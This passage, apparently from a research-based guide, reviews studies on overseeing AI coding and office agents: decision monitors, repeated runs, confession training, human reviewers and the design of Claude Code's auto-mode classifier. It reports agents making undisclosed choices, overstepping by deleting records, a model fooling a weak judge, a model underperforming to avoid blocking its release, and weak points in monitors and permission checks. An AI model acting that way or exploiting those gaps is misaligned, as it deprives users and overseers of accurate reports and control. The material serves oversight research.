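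The amount of compute the monitor uses depends on how often it runs and how much it reads. *Experiments on agent decision observability*, by the programmer hazbeen, describes a prototype that prompts the agent's model roughly once every six events to report whether it has just made a decision. A session with 600 events would therefore need about 100 extra model calls. hazbeen hadn't tried the prototype on sessions with more than 1,000 records.

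Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well monitors find consequential decisions. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software examples:

- **SpecGAP** removes several requirements, usually four or five, from the description of a program. The monitor sees the shortened description and the finished program, and has to find the behaviour that the description no longer settles. One deleted rule covered the scoring of unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of models.
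- **SilentSwap** leaves the description intact but changes five behaviours in the program without making its existing tests fail. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might accept similar ones.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses SWE-chat sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that the agent should have raised.

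For FeedbackTrace, a model drafted the labels and people revised them. Each label states the decision, its effect and what the user should have confirmed, and cites the one or two trace entries needed to prove it. A decision counts as "must disclose" if, for example, it broke an explicit constraint, changed the meaning of the task or risked substantial rework. Smaller choices that still affected the result count as "worth disclosing". The researchers could use the later objection to find the decision, but not as evidence for the label.

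Two reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100 FeedbackTrace sessions and on 92–94% of the items in the other sets. But people kept the evidence chosen in the models' drafts for only 64 of the FeedbackTrace sessions, and they revised the wording for all 100.

### How well the monitors did

Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors, first with the plain material and then with the material organised by an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), a program that does not use a model. For a trace, EBG groups each user request with the agent's actions and response. The table gives results for five of the models, with the plain score first and the EBG score second. Scores run from 0 to 1.

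| Monitor | Missing requirements (SpecGAP) | Changed behaviour (SilentSwap) | Decision identified (FeedbackTrace) | Correct evidence cited (FeedbackTrace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46, 0.51 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.49 | 0.55, 0.61 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.49, 0.56 | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.42, 0.51 | 0.55, 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48, 0.53 | 0.68, 0.71 | 0.44, 0.52 | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.38, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.60 |
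| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12, 0.22 | 0.14, 0.16 | 0.26, 0.28 | 0.34, 0.37 |

The SpecGAP score penalises both missed requirements and false findings. SilentSwap gives full credit for describing all five changes correctly and half credit for four. In FeedbackTrace, a monitor gets half credit for identifying part of the decision, and the last column is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct entry.

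None of the eight models scored above 0.52 at identifying the decision in a real session, even though they were told in the prompt that every session contained one. Longer sessions were harder. With plain traces, three of the monitors cited correct evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third.

In most failures, the monitor had the relevant entries in front of it but misjudged them. Sun and colleagues examined the FeedbackTrace failures of three monitors using EBG, with 55 to 59 failed sessions per monitor under one judge's scoring. The monitor had the relevant entries in all of these sessions, and in roughly 70–80% of failures in the other two sets. In the rest, the monitor never opened the right file or EBG left out the relevant part. Better search would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

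A separate test measured false alarms using 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't. With EBG, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%. If one in ten of a firm's runs contained such a decision, then in 100 runs GLM-5.3 would find about five of the ten and raise about 14 false alarms, so about a quarter of its flags would be right. Luna would find about nine but flag 85 runs, so reviewers would save little time compared with reading every run.

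These results probably understate what the best monitors can do, since all eight models ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, and stronger models have come out since. But FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. Decisions that nobody noticed may also be harder for a monitor to find.

Models do much better when they check claims an agent has already made. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a guide to the common types of false claim and had it check 419 reports against their traces. It scored 93% on a measure that weighs faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points more than the same model scored with a one-line request. But this method starts from the claims in a report, so it can't find a choice the report never mentions.

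A monitor can also work during the task. Sun and colleagues built EBG into Codex and tried it on five research tasks. One task was to find the best setting for a classifier, but the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases the classifier finds) mattered more. Without EBG, Codex chose accuracy and explained this assumption only afterward. Accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, while recall fell from 100% to 33%. When EBG was on, Codex asked the user before choosing. The researchers ran each task only once with EBG and once without, so the results are only illustrative.

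Using several monitors may catch more unreported decisions than using one. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) had different AI analysts look for choices that could change the findings of published papers. For 41 of the 55 affected findings, just one of the analysts identified the problem. But a flagged choice isn't necessarily an error. When experts looked closely at five cases from one analyst, they judged two of its alternatives less defensible than the original choices, and the other three only slightly qualified the papers' conclusions.

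### Running the task several times

If an instruction leaves a question open, an agent may answer it differently each time. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that models often wrote incompatible programs when given the same ambiguous prompt repeatedly.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used such differences to expose choices in data analysis. In each of 4,946 runs, an AI analyst received one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. A separate model read every transcript and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The remaining analyses still disagreed, for one dataset even about the direction of the effect. The researchers extracted each run's choices into a fixed list, which let them trace the disagreement to choices such as which variables the analyst controlled for and how it combined data from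 different years.

The small firm could run its task five times on a copy of the database with email switched off. Suppose it gets these results:

| Choice | What the five runs did | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Dates for "this quarter" | Three used the calendar quarter, two the financial quarter | Yes |
| Email template | Four used the newest, one used an older one | Yes |
| Customers in a dispute | All five included them | No |

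The five runs disagreed about dates, which shows that the instruction left the question open. The firm should ask the owner instead of taking a vote, because the majority is wrong in this case. The difference in templates is a false alarm if the owner doesn't care which one the assistant uses. The method misses the decision about customers in a dispute because all five runs made the same choice.

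Suppose a choice has two options, the agent picks the less common one with probability *q*, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all agree, and so miss the choice, is:

$$P(\text{miss}) = q^n + (1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 40%, five runs miss the choice about 9% of the time. If *q* is 10%, they miss it 59% of the time, and the firm would need 29 runs to bring that below 5%. If the agent always reads the instruction the same way, extra runs won't reveal the choice.

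This last case seems to be common. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. On 19 of the problems, GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run and none of the fixes passed the tests. This happened on 33 problems with Llama 4 Maverick, seven with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the problems may have been too hard, but on others the model misread the task the same way in every run. One problem required removing an automatic data conversion, and in all five runs Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it.

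GPT-5 made the same mistake, so switching models would not have exposed it. On sixteen other problems, only one model showed this pattern, which suggests that mixing models will sometimes help. Mixing prompts is riskier because it may create disagreements that the original instruction wouldn't have caused. In Bertran and colleagues' study, the share of analysts that found support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt encouraged them to search for it than when the prompt was sceptical.

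Repeated runs multiply the cost. Mehta's average cost per problem rose from $3.26 for one run to $16.31 for five with Claude, and from $0.62 to $3.08 with GPT-5. The deployer also needs a safe copy of every system the agent changes, because repeated runs on the live system would repeat real actions, such as sending the same letters five times.

Once the owner has settled a flagged choice, the firm can add the answer to the instruction and run the task again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that clearer instructions led agents to succeed more consistently across runs. If the recipients still differ between runs, something other than the choice of quarter must be the cause.

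### Requiring a separate report

The simplest way to ask for unreported decisions is to require the agent to report its assumptions and departures separately from its closing message. In *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding*, an early example of this advice, Osmani (2024) suggested telling a coding tool to keep a file of what it did, how and why, and warned developers to check the file themselves.

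A report like this takes one more response from the model, or a few lines written during the work. It lets a person correct the agent's assumptions, but writing an assumption down doesn't make the agent check it. When Mehta had agents state their understanding of a problem before editing any code, Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%.

A developer can also train a model to report honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After its main answer, the model receives a system message requesting a confession. It then lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score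 does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" even though the counts were wrong, then reported the failure in its confession. OpenAI had deliberately used a weak judge that such labels could fool. During training, the model got better at fooling the judge with its main answers, while its confessions became more accurate.

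Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 25% of cases, it would have failed to confess about 18% of those violations.

OpenAI says that almost all the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This eases concern about deliberate deception, but the assistant misread "this quarter" in the same way. Confessions are therefore likely to be better at revealing broken rules than choices the model didn't notice it was making.

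A follow-up paper, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to call the behaviour a failure instead of expressing doubt about whether it had happened. Results seemed to get worse on one test, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose because a high score would have prevented its release. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say why.

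Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer the questions in a confession honestly and still not reveal problems that nobody asked about. The firm should therefore add specific questions whose answers it can check against the log:

```
Report separately from the closing message:

1. Which dates did you use, and where did they come from?
2. Which customers did you leave out, and on what basis?
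3. What did you delete, overwrite or send?
4. Which listed sources did you not open?
5. Where did you depart from the instruction or the plan?
6. What else did you assume? Give the alternative and
   the log entry where the choice first took effect.
```

An agent's admission is usually easy to check because it points to something specific, but checking a claim of "nothing to report" is almost as hard as checking the work itself. Some models also admit to things they didn't do. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four kinds of behaviour, such as inventing citations, in 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

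Training a model to confess could also affect its ordinary work, since both use the same network. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a small add-on that stays off while the model works and is then switched on to write the honest report. Deployers who use someone else's model usually can't do either kind of training, so they have to rely on the prompt.

### Sources the agent opened but did not use

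Suppose the assistant reports that it took the dates from the company calendar, and the log confirms that it opened the calendar. The report and log still don't show that the calendar determined the dates. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) similarly points out that an agent may read an instruction file without adopting its contents.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, measured this gap in financial analysis. They wrote a paragraph for each of 12 US companies disclosing a specific risk, such as a settlement payment. They compared a model's investment judgement when a filing contained the paragraph with its judgement when neutral text of the same length replaced it. To see whether length mattered, they added unrelated material to lengthen the document from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. In separate calls, they asked the model about the facts in the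 paragraph.

In the shortest document, the disclosure raised the probability of a "sell" recommendation by 3.2 percentage points. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, its effect became indistinguishable from neutral text's, but the model could still retrieve the disclosure for all 12 companies at 128,000 tokens. Liu and Liu found the same gap between retrieving and using information when they removed real disclosures from 20 complete annual reports. Stronger models kept using the information in longer documents, and the largest open-weight model still showed an effect of 3.4 percentage points at 128,000 tokens.

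Giving the model more time to reason didn't restore the effect, and repeating the paragraph word for word near the decision did little. Splitting the document and summarising each part removed the effect even at 2,000 tokens, because the summaries left out the disclosure. But a short, structured restatement of the relevant facts immediately before the judgement raised the effect to 8.5 points at full length. That is more than twice the effect in the shortest document, so a restatement might also give a fact too much weight.

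The firm can use the same approach to test whether the calendar affects which contracts the assistant selects. In a copy of its systems, it changes the start of the financial year from 1 February to 1 March, so that the current quarter runs from 1 September to 30 November, and runs the task again. If the assistant opens the calendar but still selects contracts ending between November and January, it got the dates from somewhere else. The firm should run each version several times, since the dates can vary by chance. This at least doubles the number of runs, so it makes sense only for sources that inform important choices. For everyday runs, the harness can have the assistant restate the quarter's dates from the calendar just before it searches for contracts, and then check that the search uses them.

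## What reviewers catch and what they miss

Approval screens, question forms and lists of flagged decisions all depend on a person noticing what is wrong. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that people often miss problems even when they check carefully. A better display can make reviewers faster and more confident without making them more accurate.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

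In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a model checks the agent's actions, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor.

The testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

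Testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table follows from those figures:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

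If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, 943 would have been blocked. The share of blocked commands would have been only about half a percentage point higher than with auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

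In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. We can't conclude from these figures that people review plans better. Most commands are harmless, and if one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. A plan also gives users more to disagree with, including matters of taste, and they may reject one only because they have thought of a better idea. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected or approved plans contained a mistake.

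The 39% suggests that many people read plans closely enough to form an opinion. They could still overlook a misread quarter, and in the Aporia study a programmer admitted approving a plan too carelessly. A fair comparison would put the same wrong decision in a plan and in a command prompt, and count how often people caught it in each.

Auto mode replaces very little human review for many users, because they had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some or all shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

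### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, explains how the system sorts actions:

1. **Actions that change nothing**, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. **Edits to files inside the project** also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
3. **Everything else**, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action. A fast first pass errs towards blocking. A slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

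The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user goes back to approving actions manually.

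The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, though with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the saved history of the code. The customer-list assistant made a similar mistake when it treated "clean up" as permission to delete records.

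A dangerous command is easier to recognise than a plausible wrong choice. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested Anthropic's auto mode on requests that left the target or scope vague (*Measuring the Permission Gate*). Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, many of them file edits that never reached its classifier. The company has since strengthened auto mode, so the rate may be lower now.

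In the small firm's case, auto mode might have stopped the assistant from deleting the older records. It probably wouldn't have stopped the letters, because the owner had asked for them. The classifier also couldn't have read the company calendar through the agent's tool results, so it couldn't have detected that the dates were wrong.

### Real sessions, output and the limits of the evidence

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto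 mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

Unlike the experiment, these sessions involve real tasks, but users chose the mode themselves. Some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode falls even if the agent does just as much damage.

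The output figures have the same weakness. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests. But keen users of the agent probably adopt new settings sooner, so auto mode may not explain the difference. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how much the work was worth.

The experiment avoids self-selection, but its setting was artificial, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no stake in the code. A developer protecting their own project might look harder, although one with a deadline might not. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and each appeared in the middle of unrelated work. The result is strong evidence that people who click through dozens of command prompts are a poor last defence, but much weaker evidence about an owner who reads a handful of decisions about their own customers.

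The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't work, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post named after the announcement, he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Anthropic cites an outside company's test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test can't show that auto mode contributed much.

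Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals data, and he doubts any version of auto mode could prevent this. He would rather deny the agent access to harmful tools and sensitive data, as a permission scope does.

Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Given how the testers performed, this advice helps only if users examine the changes carefully instead of clicking through another prompt.

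### What the prompt lets people judge

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task. Participants who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven on average.

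Each prompt described the action in plain words, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money. This may partly explain why the result differs from Anthropic's, but Yan's participants also had reason to stay alert, because they saw only 18 prompts and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal.

Reviewers were worst at refusing actions that seemed helpful. Of those asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had requested the call. Only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. A renewal letter to a customer whose contract ended last month is more like the call than the post, because it resembles the work the owner requested.

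Another group first set its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Overall, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. Setting the rules may have made people feel that things were already under control, although Yan didn't test this explanation. Yan also recruited part of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

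Approval prompts for coding agents usually show a command, but the text may not reveal what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved something without enough information to judge it. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can do anything. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted to know whether an action matched their wishes, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Reviewers often can't tell any of this from the text of a command.

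Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested showing the approver a command's effects before it decides. Their prototype, Caper, first runs each command in a closed copy of the system. It records which files changed and which network connections the command attempted, then gives a short report to a model that allows or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the earlier state.

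The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and the same command, but harmless code behind it. They then varied what the approving model could read:

| What the model could read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
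| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Given predicted effects, the model prevented harm but still blocked most of the safe commands. With the observed effects, it could distinguish safe commands from dangerous ones. Under Claude Code's auto mode, which isn't shown the effects, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. That fell to 6.9% when Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode with Caper.

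The approver in these tests was a model, so the results may not carry over to people. A trial run can't send real emails, but a harness can intercept the messages and list who would have received them.

### Checks that never reach the error

Reviewers also miss errors when they can see the whole result and try to check it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned everyone that those checks covered only basic functions.

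Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). The researchers traced how far they got in each task:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. Most of the loss came from checking the wrong thing. In 23 tasks people only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Lack of effort was rarely the problem, since they did extra checking in all but six tasks.

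One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but running the example again or testing a cancelled charge would not. To choose the right test, a person has to realise that the code might mishandle refunds. In five of the 35 cases, participants produced evidence that revealed a fault but failed to recognise what it meant.

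Participants also had little sense of when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were almost as confident as when they had fixed it. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes for fixed defects and 5.8 for missed ones, although fixing a defect itself takes time.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task without a defect came in between, they fixed it in one of 11 cases. Only six people were in that second group, so the effect may be much weaker than it looks. The success rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects Dissanayake and colleagues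 planted.

The larger firm's owner could make the same kind of mistake by checking the names, spelling and dates in ten of the 180 renewal letters, which would all match the database. The owner would find the error only by looking for the missing January customers, and would probably not think to do that without first considering which months the quarter covers.

### Explanations that raise confidence

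The last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a list of the agent's assumptions helps people think of the right check. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots.

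In the first study, participants used the unmodified agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price, and only two people noticed. Participants found the long trace tiring to read, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

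For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a list set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each kind of summary was used for different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments also suggest that the kind of summary mattered, because those who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

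The third study combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, and each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
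| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't report the second row, but it can be calculated from their averages. The rise from 72.9% to 77.1% amounts to two judgements out of 48, both cases where people no longer rejected a correct answer. People caught no more errors with the new display than before, though they found errors faster and were more confident when they missed one.

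The ticks may have added to the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Some participants also wanted to know what the agent hadn't looked for, which a list of completed requirements doesn't show. With 12 participants, the study could have been too small to detect a real improvement. Participants were also free to search the web and redo the task themselves, which few people would do every day. A working product would have to generate the lists automatically and would sometimes get them wrong.

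### Options the agent set aside

Reviewers can question a decision more easily if they can see the alternatives. Atlas, a research tool from the Allen Institute for AI, displays an agent's work as a tree that starts from the user's goal. Its branches show which directions the agent pursued, which it put off and which it ruled out, with a reason for each one it ruled out.

In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers reviewed two long runs, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. An average run lasted 84 minutes and contained about 22 postponed options and six that the agent had ruled out. The chat log described the same options, but participants often couldn't find them there. Their median rating of how well they understood the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat log. They also found the work less demanding with Atlas, although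 three thought it was easier to keep their place in the ordinary display.

Eight participants treated the abandoned options as ideas for what to do next. In a trial of about a week with six of the researchers, one had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had worked, but the tree showed that the agent had never obtained the intended data.

That anecdote is the closest the study comes to measuring accuracy, since its other results are participants' ratings. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that Atlas helps people verify an agent's work. Given the results for requirements and assumptions, a person's feeling of understanding is weak evidence that they would catch an error. Like decision records, the tree also leaves out any option the agent never considered.

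### Rules for displaying decisions

Together, these studies support four rules for a screen where someone reviews an agent's decisions, though none tested all four at once.

| Rule | Evidence | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Show few items | Anthropic's testers caught less after 50 prompts | Inferred from the decline, since the experiment didn't compare short and long lists |
| Show the alternatives | People found abandoned options more easily in Suh and colleagues' tree | Tested for ease of understanding, not for accuracy |
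| Put the evidence beside each item | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants found errors faster | Tested as part of a larger display, which did not help people catch more errors |
| Show effects before explanations | Observed effects helped the model in Wu and colleagues' tests | Effects tested with a model; the benefit for people and the order are inferred |

Several pieces of indirect evidence support the last rule. People who focused on the agent's steps accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed reasonable, and Anthropic's classifier did better without the agent's explanations and tool results. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may be persuaded before looking at anything else. The screen can therefore hide the agent's reasons behind a button, so the owner can still read them after looking at the effects.

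For the third rule, as with the log, the harness should supply the evidence where it can. A tick should mean that something other than the agent checked the item, and the screen should label any unchecked item. *Looks Fine to Me* reports that people rarely think of the one test that would expose a mistake, so the screen should show the cases where the two options lead to different results.

Applied to the approval screen for the larger firm's 180 letters, the rules might give this version, with invented customer names:

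```
Renewal letters: 2 decisions to check, none sent yet

1. Who gets a letter?
   Now:      contracts ending October to December
   Instead:  contracts ending November to January
             59 lose their letter   e.g. Hill Bakery, ended 31 Oct
             51 gain a letter       e.g. Lind Optics, ends 15 Jan
   Evidence: contract database, read by the system
   [Use the first]   [Use the second]   [Agent's reason]

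2. Who is left out because of a dispute?
   Now:      nobody
   Instead:  any customers you name: ________
   Evidence: none, nobody has checked
   [Leave out nobody]   [Leave out these]   [Agent's reason]
```

The two named customers are the most useful part of the first item. An owner who skims past "October to December" may still remember that Hill Bakery's contract has already ended, or that Lind Optics is due for renewal in January. The system can pick such examples from the contract database by comparing the two lists of recipients, as long as the firm has told it about the financial quarter. Neither decision has a default, so the owner must answer both before approving the batch.

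## Choosing which decisions to review and testing the choice

The larger firm's approval screen shows two of the dozen or so decisions the assistant made. Someone has to choose which ones appear, because every extra item takes the owner's time and may distract them from one that matters more. That choice depends on how much time and attention the review takes, how serious a mistake would be, and how likely the owner is to notice it.

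### The costs of delegation

Economists have long studied this trade-off in delegation between people. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, describe an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to decide. They divide the resulting agency costs into three parts:

- **Monitoring** is what the principal spends on observing and controlling the agent, including through budget limits and operating rules.
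- **Bonding** is what the agent spends to guarantee that it won't harm the principal, or that it will pay compensation if it does.
- **Residual loss** is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have served the principal best.

The owner's time at the approval screen and the time spent writing a knowledge scope are monitoring costs. Letters sent to the wrong customers are residual loss. Bonding is harder to find here, since the assistant has nothing of its own to pledge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) classifies limits built into the agent as bonding, though Jensen and Meckling would probably call them monitoring if the deployer pays for them.

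Jensen and Meckling expected agents to diverge from their principals because people pursue their own interests. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that residual loss remains even if an AI agent has no interests of its own, because the principal can't write down the whole objective, the agent uses information the principal never sees, and the principal sees the results but not how the agent reached them. Incentive pay can't fix any of these problems, so deployers have to rely on review and limits.

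The goal is to minimise the total cost, which usually means accepting some residual loss. Darapaneni and colleagues express the expected cost per action as:

$$T(a) = r(1-a) + h\,a\,(1+\beta a)$$

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *r* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the basic expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* is how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If *h* is less than *r*, the cheapest value of *a* is (*r* − *h*) / (2*βh*), up to a maximum of 100%. With *β* at 1.5, this is 78% when *h* is 30% of *r* and 8% when *h* is 80% of *r*. Once *h* reaches *r*, the deployer should review everything.

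Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured these quantities for a working agent. The model also treats all actions alike and assumes that review catches every error. It shows why the best policy may be to review only some actions, but a deployer still has to decide which ones.

### Four review policies

Approving every action lets a person stop a mistake before it does harm, even if nobody predicted that kind of mistake. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

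This policy works poorly when there are many actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews and then gets worse with each one. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a difficult set of 125 actions, sending the reviewer 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so the simulation doesn't show where a real reviewer's limit lies.

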